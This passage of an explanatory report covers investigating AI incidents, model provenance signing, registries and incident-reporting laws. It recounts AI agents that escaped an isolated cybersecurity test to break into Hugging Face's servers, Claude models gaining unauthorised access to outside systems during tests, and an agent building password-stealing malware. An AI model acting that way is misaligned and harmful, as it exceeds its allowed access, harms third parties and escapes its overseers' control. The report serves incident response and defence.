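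### What a rerun requires

To repeat an incident, an investigator needs the exact version of every component and the full text that the model received, which includes stored notes, search results and anything the template added, as well as what the user typed. The log should also record the temperature and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. With the same seed, software and hardware, a model on one computer will usually repeat its answer. On a busy server it may not, because processing many requests together can cause small rounding differences that change a word. An exact repeat helps confirm that the log is accurate, but finding the cause still takes many runs with different seeds.

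Tool use is harder to repeat, partly because the model could send a harmful email again. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, AISI used Petri, a program in which language models simulate everything the tested model interacts with. The investigator then has to consider whether the tested model behaves differently because the simulation is unrealistic.

Searching old logs can reveal missed incidents and a shared cause. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet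 access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. Someone who saw only one of the four transcripts would have had much less reason to suspect the partner's setup.

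If a model has trained itself further since the incident, even complete logs may not be enough to identify the cause. A correct answer from the current version could mean that the fault was in another component, or that later training removed it. A model that trains on its own conversations may also have learned from the bad one, which could make the fault more or less common.

Saved versions help narrow down when the fault appeared. Suppose an agency has kept 30 nightly versions, and the fault persisted after it first appeared. Testing the middle version shows which half of the month to search, and repeating this finds the right night in five steps. At 200 reruns a step, the search takes 1,000 reruns, and the investigator can then read one night's training data instead of a month's. Without saved versions, the agency could try to recreate the model by repeating the training, but it would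 need all the data in the original order, and the result might still differ.

### How investigators identified the Hugging Face intruder

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloaded model that it ran on its own servers. The reconstruction took hours instead of days, but it didn't reveal who had sent the agents or which model they used. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or a downloaded one.

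The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the test.

OpenAI didn't know this when it read the disclosure. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the test, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

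OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, when they compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an account that the agents were using at an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The three matches together were stronger evidence than matching credentials alone, because the agents had collected some credentials from public pages, where another intruder could have found them too.

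This identification required records from both sides but no test of a model's behaviour. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but couldn't name the attacker, while OpenAI could identify its agents but didn't know what they had done to Hugging Face. If a criminal had been running a downloaded model, nobody on the attacking side would have come forward to compare evidence.

OpenAI's records also separated the actions of two models. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One repeated an earlier attack on a different server, and another read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential from the agents' shared message board. Because agents could use what others had stolen, an action can be correctly attributed to more than one model.

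The reason for the behaviour is harder to establish. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents that revived the message board had also trained during a period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. Either could have contributed, but a proper substitution test would require training comparison models without these features. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and moved its saved versions into restricted storage, so it can still study the model as it was. It also concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, so their absence from the test probably contributed too.

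### The ARTEX leak

Investigators of the fake Llama model that JFrog reported in November 2026 identified the attacking system but not the person behind it. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, an AI agent called ARTEX had built the password-stealing program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including the agent's OpenAI access key and task list and a database password. The leak also showed that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 through a reseller of AI model access and was operating a phishing server.

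JFrog is highly confident that the malicious model came from an ARTEX task, but nobody has identified the person directing it. The uploader's account used two names, and neither led to anyone.

All the evidence came from the operator's leaked settings and files, so JFrog didn't have to recognise GPT-5.4 from its writing or compare its weights with another model's. The leaked material shows that someone used GPT-5.4 to build malware, but not that the model had a fault. The access key could still be a useful lead, because OpenAI or the reseller may be able to match it to a customer. An agent running a downloaded model wouldn't have needed such a key. An attacker could also plant someone else's key to mislead investigators, who would therefore want to check it against the reseller's records.

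### Dividing responsibility

Identifying the operator doesn't settle what the operator owes. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". But Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The article also predicts that the incident will raise questions about liability. Lack of intent matters a great deal in criminal law, but people can owe compensation for harm they cause through carelessness.

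A party can contribute to an incident without being responsible for it. The July break-in depended on flaws in Artifactory, weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers and access credentials that users had left exposed. Removing any one of these might have stopped it, yet few people would hold a user who exposed a password responsible for the whole attack. OpenAI had built the models, was running them and had set their task, so it made most of the decisions that created the risk.

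With a custom model, these decisions often belong to different parties. In the letting agency's case, the contractor trained the adapter, another company changed the template, and a third developed the base model. A tenant who paid for repairs because of the chatbot doesn't need to work out which of them caused the error. The agency chose to answer its tenants with a chatbot, so it is the natural party to refund them, and it can then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Similarly, when several parties' faults combine to cause one loss, many legal systems let the victim claim all of it from any of them, and the parties then divide it among themselves.

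How the suppliers should divide the blame depends on what each party knew, what it told the others, and how easily it could have prevented the harm. Suppose the contractor warned in writing that the adapter was safe only with the supplied template, and the installer ignored the warning. The installer is then mostly to blame. If the contractor never mentioned this, the installer had no reason to think a generic template would be dangerous, and much of the blame moves to the contractor. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so they don't show how to divide the blame.

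There is a good argument for putting most of the responsibility on whoever assembles the final system. If the contractor had tested the adapter with its own template, and the template's author had tested the template on the base model, both would have seen a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Only someone who tested the combination could have seen the 4 per cent failure rate. Holding the assembler responsible also gives it a reason to demand proper documentation from its suppliers.

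However, the party that assembles the system may be a small business with no AI expertise. If it always pays for the harm, suppliers have less reason to document their work or warn about known problems. The base developer usually has more money and expertise, but it can't test its model with every adapter someone might train later. Holding it responsible for all of them would discourage it from releasing weights. It is more reasonable to hold the developer responsible for faults it could have found in the base model, and for failing to pass on warnings once it knows of a fault.

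A host's responsibility should grow with what it knows. When the first tenant complains, the host may have no reason to suspect a problem beyond that tenant's adapter. After similar complaints about 50 models with the same base, only the host can see the pattern, and it can easily test all 50. The publisher of a downloaded model may never receive those complaints, so it has less opportunity to act after release and more reason to test carefully beforehand.

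Users range from the tenant who asks an ordinary question and isn't to blame for the answer to the person who directed ARTEX. Someone who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards is responsible for what they do with it, but a host that ignored repeated signs of abuse may share the blame.

This works only if investigators can establish who changed what. If the contractor and the installer each accuse the other of replacing the template, the 800 reruns can show that the replacement mattered, but not who made the change.

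## Signed records of how a model was made

If the contractor had signed a list of every file it supplied when it delivered its work, anyone could check whether the template running at the letting agency was on it. That could settle much of the contractor's dispute with the installer. Signed records like this, called provenance records, could also help a responder find other models made from the same base or data without testing them one by one.

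### Hashes and signatures

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but an attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash published next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem with a pair of linked keys. The publisher uses a private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the file changes, the check fails, and only someone with the private key can make a new signature that passes.

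The user still has to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, has the publisher log in with an existing account, such as an email account, and issues a certificate that links the account to a new key. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* (2026), the certificate lasts about ten minutes, and the publisher throws the key away after signing. A timestamp or an entry in a public log proves that the signature was made within those ten minutes.

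### From the base model to the letting agency

Suppose everyone involved in the letting agency's chatbot had kept signed records. The developer of the base model would first sign the model's files, usually in the OpenSSF Model Signing format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this format as a list of all the files and their hashes, with one signature covering the list. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the weights.

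The contractor would check that signature before training the adapter. The training service would then record what it did, using SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a format designed for software. SLSA records contain the identity of the build service, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of every input, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For an adapter, the inputs are the base model, the training data and the code.

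Next, the contractor would combine the adapter, base model, template and settings into a package and sign all of it. Many publishers sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters templates and other unsigned files. It notes that signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

Finally, the agency's software would check the package before loading it. If the installer had swapped the template, the check would fail unless the installer signed a new package in its own name. The software can also apply other rules at this point. In a demonstration in *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026), a group of servers rejected a correctly signed model because its record listed an unacceptable licence.

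### What each kind of record proves

Mikhalev's servers read the licence from a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX 3, both have fields for AI models and datasets. A fifth standard, C2PA, attaches a signed history to a file such as a photograph, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this to models, training data and AI output.

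| Format | Main contents | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Hashes of a model's files | The signer approved exactly these files |
| SLSA provenance | Build service, instructions, inputs | The service reported making the file this way |
| CycloneDX | Components, ancestors, datasets, licences | The signer declared these facts |
| SPDX 3 | Similar facts, with links such as "trained on" | The signer declared these facts |
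| C2PA | Origin and editing history of a file | The signer made these claims about this file |

C2PA could help trace a fake photograph to the system that generated it. It is less useful for the false repair advice, because a tenant who copies the answer into an email normally won't copy the attached record with it.

### Finding every affected model

A simplified record of the contractor's adapter might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

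```
output:    repairs adapter, version 3   sha256:7d02…
input:     base model                   sha256:91c4…
input:     lease dataset                sha256:5be0…
input:     training code                sha256:e6a1…
settings:  rank 16, three passes
made by:   training service, job 8812
signed:    4 March 2026
```

The record for the finished package would list the adapter, base model and template as its inputs. If a responder puts all the input-output pairs into a table called `links`, and a list of running models into another called `deployments`, this query finds every deployed model that descends from the base or used the dataset:

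```
WITH RECURSIVE affected(item) AS (
  VALUES ('sha256:91c4…'), ('sha256:5be0…')
  UNION
  SELECT links.output
  FROM links JOIN affected ON links.input = affected.item
)
SELECT DISTINCT operator, model
FROM deployments JOIN affected ON deployments.model = affected.item;
```

The query starts with the hashes of the base and the dataset. It adds everything made from them, then everything made from those, until it finds nothing new. The last two lines keep only the models that someone is running. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes GUAC, a tool that does something similar for software by turning bills of materials and signed records into a searchable graph.

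None of the five formats supplies the `deployments` table. A host can make one for its own servers, but nobody has a complete list of the computers running a downloaded model.

### How many models have these records

The `links` table would also have large gaps. When Horwitz and colleagues drew their atlas, fewer than 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face named a parent, and many of the named parents are hard to trace. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, examined 760,460 models in July 2024. In 16,477 cases, the publisher had given the base model's name without its owner, and names are not unique (40 different models were called "roberta-base"). Another 2,501 declarations matched no known model, and 675 models named themselves as their own base. Stalnaker points out that these errors go unnoticed because a model with a false ancestor still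 works, whereas software won't install if its list of components is wrong.

Records of training data are also incomplete. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an automatic tool to create a CycloneDX record for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a licence for 73 per cent of them and a dataset for 39 per cent, but a meaningful description for only 211 models. It found no statement of intended use for any model, probably as much because of the tool's limits as because of publishers' omissions. A search of these records by dataset would miss most of the models, and less popular models may be worse documented.

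*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Outsiders couldn't easily check those signatures because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). Some large publishers have since adopted the OpenSSF Model Signing standard. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue, and the security company HiddenLayer reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, is adopting the standard.

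Few users check the signatures that exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), six AI models installing research software opened signatures or similar records in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified none. The study recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant, because using a more expensive model didn't help.

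### The compressed copy

Even when a developer signs a model, many people run a compressed 4-bit copy made by someone else. The copy has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that doesn't prove they compressed the original faithfully. To confirm that, someone has to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that none of 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories recorded enough information to rebuild their files reliably. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories and could reproduce only one from the published instructions. The instructions left out both the number of bits used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. When Liu and Tsai supplied these, they reproduced seven of the eight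 files exactly on a standard PC processor. A few extra lines in each record would therefore solve most of the problem for recent files. Rebuilding still can't detect a fault in the original weights, because the rebuilt file will have the same fault.

### The privacy-filter impostor

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter became the top trending model on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a nearly identical model card that linked to OpenAI's documentation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the main difference was an instruction to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. The harmful part of the script was in a function whose name suggested that it verified the files' integrity.

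The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and all but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. The number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

Verifying the publisher's identity could have exposed the impostor, provided that OpenAI signed its real model and users' software required OpenAI's signature. The attacker could copy OpenAI's model card but couldn't sign as OpenAI. The software would also have to check the signature before running any script from the repository.

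Checking only that a model has a valid signature wouldn't have been enough, because the attacker could have signed the files as Open-OSS. In 2023, Google proposed that hubs put a badge on every signed model, but an impostor could get that badge too. Displaying the signer's verified name would be safer. OpenSSF's command-line tool handles this well for Sigstore signatures by requiring users to enter the identity they expect.

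That works for a famous publisher, but most custom models come from people the user has never heard of. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same malicious script, all from an account called anthfu. Several had names typical of hobbyists' altered models, so a user would have had no signer to expect. Of the 190,136 publishers in Stalnaker's data, 61.5 per cent had only one public model. A stranger's signature is still useful after an incident, because responders can look for other models with the same signer, but an attacker can open a new account for each model.

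### A signed model that misbehaves

Suppose the contractor signed the adapter honestly and the installer kept the right template, but the training data contained a false rule about repairs. Every signature would pass and the chatbot would still mislead tenants, because a signature proves who published the adapter but is no evidence that the adapter gives good advice.

Many harmful software files have already had valid records. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools. According to SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the record format, they planted code in stored files that TanStack's release process later reused. The code took the process's login token and published the packages, whose provenance records correctly identified TanStack's repository and release process. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised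 in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance.

The records can still help investigators. Attackers compromised the image-recognition software Ultralytics in December 2024, first through its normal release process and later with a stolen access token. The first malicious releases had valid provenance records and the later ones had none, so investigators could tell the two routes apart (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). In the letting agency's case, investigators could use the record to identify the exact dataset, find the false rule in it, and then trace other adapters trained on the same dataset.

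A check at loading could also require evidence of how a model behaves. For example, the agency could refuse to load any model without a signed result from the housing charity's tenancy-law test. The signature would show that the charity had tested that exact version, though the test could still miss a fault.

### False, missing and forged records

A signed record can still be false. If the contractor wrote its own record, it could leave out a dataset it had no right to use. It is safer for the training service to write and sign the record, because the service loads the base model itself and can hash the data it receives. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that do this during training, some of which use special hardware to make the record harder to fake. When someone trains a model at home, others usually have to trust that person's record, although a lineage test can check the declared base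 model if the weights are available.

Honest people also leave gaps in these records. If a model's record omits its parent, the query misses that model and all its descendants. The chains of declared ancestry in Stalnaker's data averaged 6.2 models. If 90 per cent of records named the parent correctly and the omissions were independent, the query would find only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the models five generations below a faulty base.

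Records that identify models by name instead of by hash or permanent identifier can also become wrong when a model is renamed. Stalnaker found 596 renamed models. npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, had the same weakness because it let some publishers prove who they were by the name of their code repository. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish new versions of the packages linked to it.

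Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore's temporary keys are meant to limit this danger, but Chainguard found a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's software accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every file. Its maintainers released fixes on 22 November 2026, the day Chainguard reported the flaw, but these protect only people who install them.

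### Hobbyists and nightly models

Signing a model takes one command, so it is little work for a hobbyist. Privacy may be a bigger concern, because a public Sigstore signature permanently links the model to the account used to sign it. Someone who publishes under a pseudonym could sign with a separate account or their own key. Recording every dataset and setting takes more effort than signing, but hubs could reduce it by automatically filling in the base model's hash when a user trains or converts a model with their tools.

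When a personal model trains every night, hashing the changes is quick if they are all in an adapter. Hashing a 34-megabyte adapter takes less than a second, and the base model's signature stays valid. If training changes all the weights, the computer has to hash the whole file again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes recalculating only the parts that changed, but that saves little when nearly every weight has changed.

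Publishing a record every night would be excessive, because a million such models would add 365 million entries a year to a public log, and the entries could reveal when owners used their models. The owner's device could instead keep a private list of nightly hashes, signed with the device's own key, and publish nothing unless the owner shared the model. The most useful item on that list is the hash of the base model, because the device could compare it with published warnings without revealing what the owner had taught the model.

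## Registries and incident reporting duties

Responders could use signed records to find which models descend from a faulty base, but not who is running them. They could get help with this from a registry, a maintained list that links models or their operators to identifiers and accountable parties. Its value in an incident depends on what it lists, who must register and what it lets an authority do.

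### Existing registries

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for listed purposes such as deciding who gets a university place. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must register themselves and their systems before the systems go on the market or into use. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go in a restricted section. Authorities can demand the documentation and training data of any high-risk system, so the database mainly helps them find out who to ask for it.

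The database has no entries yet because the Commission hasn't launched it. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the launch is now likely in the second half of 2027. It is also unclear whether the duty to register has begun. Amendments in July 2026 postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, but not the separate article on registration, which took effect on 2 August 2026. A company could reasonably argue that the registration article applies to no systems until the classification rules take effect.

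Some providers will decide that their system isn't high-risk even though its purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission proposed to stop requiring these providers to register. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while critics feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The final version keeps the requirement but asks for less information (Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*). Without the requirement, a provider that had wrongly exempted itself would not appear in any register when something went wrong.

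China already runs a two-level registry. A company has to file a generative AI service with the national internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. If an application only calls a model that is already filed, its operator registers it with a local office instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications up to 31 October. At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so registrations are growing faster than filings.

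Each application must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses. If a filed model turns out to be faulty, anyone can search for applications that display its number, which partly substitutes for the missing list of deployments. The regulator can also take down services that should have filed but didn't, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

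Three of the services filed in September and October run on users' phones. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports seven more from the previous two months. Each registry entry covers a whole service, so if a service ran on a million phones and the model on each had learned from its owner, all of those models would still share one entry.

New York is creating a much shorter list. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Developers of these models count as large if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). Large developers must give the state's Department of Financial Services their contact details and some ownership information, and pay a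 share of the running costs (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). A responder could use this list to reach the developer of a frontier model, but not to find a letting agency that uses an altered version of it.

### Identifiers for running systems

Registries describe models, services or companies, but an investigation often starts with a single conversation or email. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, propose identifiers for running instances of AI systems, such as one chat session or one agent carrying out a task. People who dealt with an agent could use its identifier to find out who was responsible for it, or quote it in a complaint. South and colleagues, also cited by Rao and colleagues, propose giving agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting one online service act for a user on another.

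Suppose the letting agency's repair-booking agent sends a plumber to the wrong address. If the booking carried an instance identifier, the host could go straight to that session in its logs and see which version of the adapter was running. With only a model number, the host would have to search every session for the right one.

This works only if the operator attaches the identifier. A fraudster can leave it off, or copy an honest agent's identifier if the recipient's software doesn't check a signature. Websites could encourage operators to attach identifiers by turning away agents without a valid one. But according to Rao and colleagues, agent identifiers are not yet standardised.

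Chan and colleagues also warn that an identifier can expose a user even if it contains nothing about them, because the times and details in an incident report may be enough to work out who they are. If a chatbot has 12 users, a report of a broken boiler on Tuesday morning could identify the tenant.

### The case for registering every custom model

The argument for universal registration has four premises:

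1. Operators register their models.
2. People can tie an incident to the right entry.
3. The entries stay current.
4. Someone can act on them.

If all four are true, a responder can trace a complaint to the operator, and from there find every other model with the same base.

A registration duty would be easy to comply with for hosted models, because the host could register each one automatically when training finished. It would be much harder for downloaded models. China can use app stores to enforce its rules, but a model that someone downloads from a hub and runs in an office never passes through one. Horwitz and colleagues found that most models on Hugging Face didn't name a parent model, even though doing so takes less effort than registering. A legal duty would probably persuade more companies to register, but not people who use a model for crime.

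An incident is easy to match to its registry entry if the chat window displays a registration number. The number is less useful when one product, such as Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, contains several models, because it may not show which one gave the bad answer. Like a C2PA record, it also gets lost when a tenant copies the answer into an email.

China's figures suggest that registry entries don't keep up with new model versions. The regulator reported one changed filing in September and October, when there were more than 1,100 filed services. If companies had replaced each service's model once a year, about 185 would have changed in those two months. A universal registry could avoid the problem by recording only facts that rarely change, such as the operator, the host and the hash of the base model. The operator would keep its own list of versions.

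Where a model runs determines whether anyone can act on its registry entry. A host can switch off a model the same day, but if the model has been downloaded, the authority may only be able to write to its owner. The authority also needs enough staff to process reports. The million small models in the earlier example led to 600 reports a day. If reading each report and finding the model's entry took half an hour, this would take 300 hours a day, or about 40 full-time staff, before anyone investigated the cause.

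The registry leads to action only when all four premises hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that, for hosted models, the first three premises each hold in 95 per cent of cases and the last in 90 per cent. The registry would then lead to action in 0.95³ × 0.9, or 77 per cent, of incidents. If the figures for downloaded models were 30, 50, 50 and 20 per cent, the result would be only 1.5 per cent. These figures are guesses, but the gap would remain even if they were wrong by a lot. Universal registration would add the most information about downloaded models, but it would work less well for them than for hosted models, whose hosts already have most of the information.

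### Registering bases, hosts or high-risk uses

Narrower registries would need far fewer entries.

| What is registered | Whom a responder could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | The developer of a faulty base | Whoever is running its descendants |
| Hosts | Customers whose hosted models have a faulty ancestor | Downloaded models |
| Operators of high-risk uses | The operator, wherever the model runs | Everyday uses, such as answering tenants |

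Registering hosts brings the most benefit for the least effort. An authority could send every host the hash of a faulty base model, and each host could search its own records and warn the affected customers. The authority would need to know only how many customers were affected. A list of base models would give people one place to report inherited faults, and it could be short because fine-tuned models are heavily concentrated in a few families. Registering high-risk operators is the only one of these options that covers downloaded models, and it covers them where mistakes are likely to do the most damage.

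A threshold based on the number of users would be a poor way to shorten the list. Chambers reports that Chinese AI companion services must have a security assessment when they reach certain sizes, such as a million registered users. A million custom models with 12 users each would serve 12 million people, but none of the models would be anywhere near that threshold.

Together, the three narrower registries would provide most of the benefit of a universal one, but they would not cover the letting agency if it ran a downloaded model.

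### Privacy, cost and open development

A universal registry would reveal who made a model and perhaps why. That could be sensitive for a law firm preparing a client's merger, or for a person who trained a model on their own medical notes. The registry could leave out the purpose and training data and restrict access, as the EU will for police systems. These limits would protect companies well, since their existence is public anyway, but would protect individuals less, since having a personal model may itself be private. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, and a registry could sensibly make the same exception.

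If people have to fill in forms, the amount of work is a serious objection to a registry. At half an hour per entry, registering a million models would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work. Hosts could register models automatically with little effort, but hobbyists and small firms with downloaded models would have to register their own. New York can charge a few very large companies for its registry, but collecting small fees from a million operators would be much harder.

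Requiring hobbyists to register models before publishing them could also discourage many from sharing their work, and an authority that could remove unregistered models would in effect be deciding who may publish. Applying the duty to businesses that offer a service, instead of people who publish weights, would avoid most of these problems. The AI Act does something similar by exempting free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules. But a hobbyist's faulty model could then spread to thousands of small firms before anyone had to register it.

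### Who has to report an incident

Several laws also require companies to report incidents, because a registry doesn't show when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents involving their own models within 15 days of discovering an incident (Mayer Brown, 2025). The deadline is shorter when there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

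New York's deadline will be 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that investigates slowly could therefore report an incident much more than three days after the first complaint. The state may also accept federal rules as an alternative, according to Davis Polk. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027.

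The EU has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
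| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or sooner in an emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
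| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

The EU's incident reporting rule for high-risk systems has the same timing problem as the duty to register. The reporting article took effect in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a model training itself every night would count as such a change.

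After a serious incident, a provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If the model learns every night, the provider would be wise to save the version involved and pause training at once.

The reporting duty for models with systemic risk already applies, and regulators are using it. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in that case but might not in future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Both companies are among the largest developers, and the incidents the Commission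 asked about had already been in the news.

### A tenant in hospital

Suppose the letting agency's custom model tells a tenant that she has to pay to repair her boiler. She can't afford the repair, so she keeps using the boiler and ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

In California or New York, the agency would have no duty to report this, because it isn't a frontier developer. The adapter in the earlier example took about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, roughly 300 million times fewer than the threshold. If the base model is small, its developer is exempt too.

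If the base is a frontier model, its developer has reporting duties, but this incident is too small to trigger them. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a catastrophic risk that materialises, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York defines catastrophic risk the same way (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Losing control of a frontier model also counts if someone dies or is injured, but a false answer about repairs is not really a loss of control.

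In California, the developer might have another defence if the fault was in the customer's adapter. Mayer Brown notes that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

In the EU, the poisoning would count as a serious incident, because the definition includes serious harm to a person's health even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. But answering tenants' questions isn't on the list of high-risk purposes, so the reporting rule doesn't apply. The agency also hasn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model, because its training falls far below the one-third threshold. The base developer would have to report the incident only if its model had systemic risk. Even then, the developer might never hear of the poisoning, because none of these reporting rules requires the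 agency to tell it.

The result would be different if the agency used the model to choose between job applicants, which is a high-risk purpose. From December 2027, it would have up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The agency would probably count as the provider, because it had the system developed and put it into use under its own name. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the agency might have to report a single discriminatory rejection but not the poisoning.

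These thresholds also miss small harms that add up. Two million tenants would have to lose $500 each to reach $1 billion, and nobody would be adding up losses spread over thousands of agencies. A rule that counted related cases would suit custom models better. For example, it could require a host to report a harmful fault once the host had confirmed it in ten customers' models, even if no single customer had lost much.

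### Joining related reports

Existing reports would be hard to connect even if more people had to file them. California requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model (CounselStack). New York requires the same information, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither state requires the report to identify the model's version, base or adapter.

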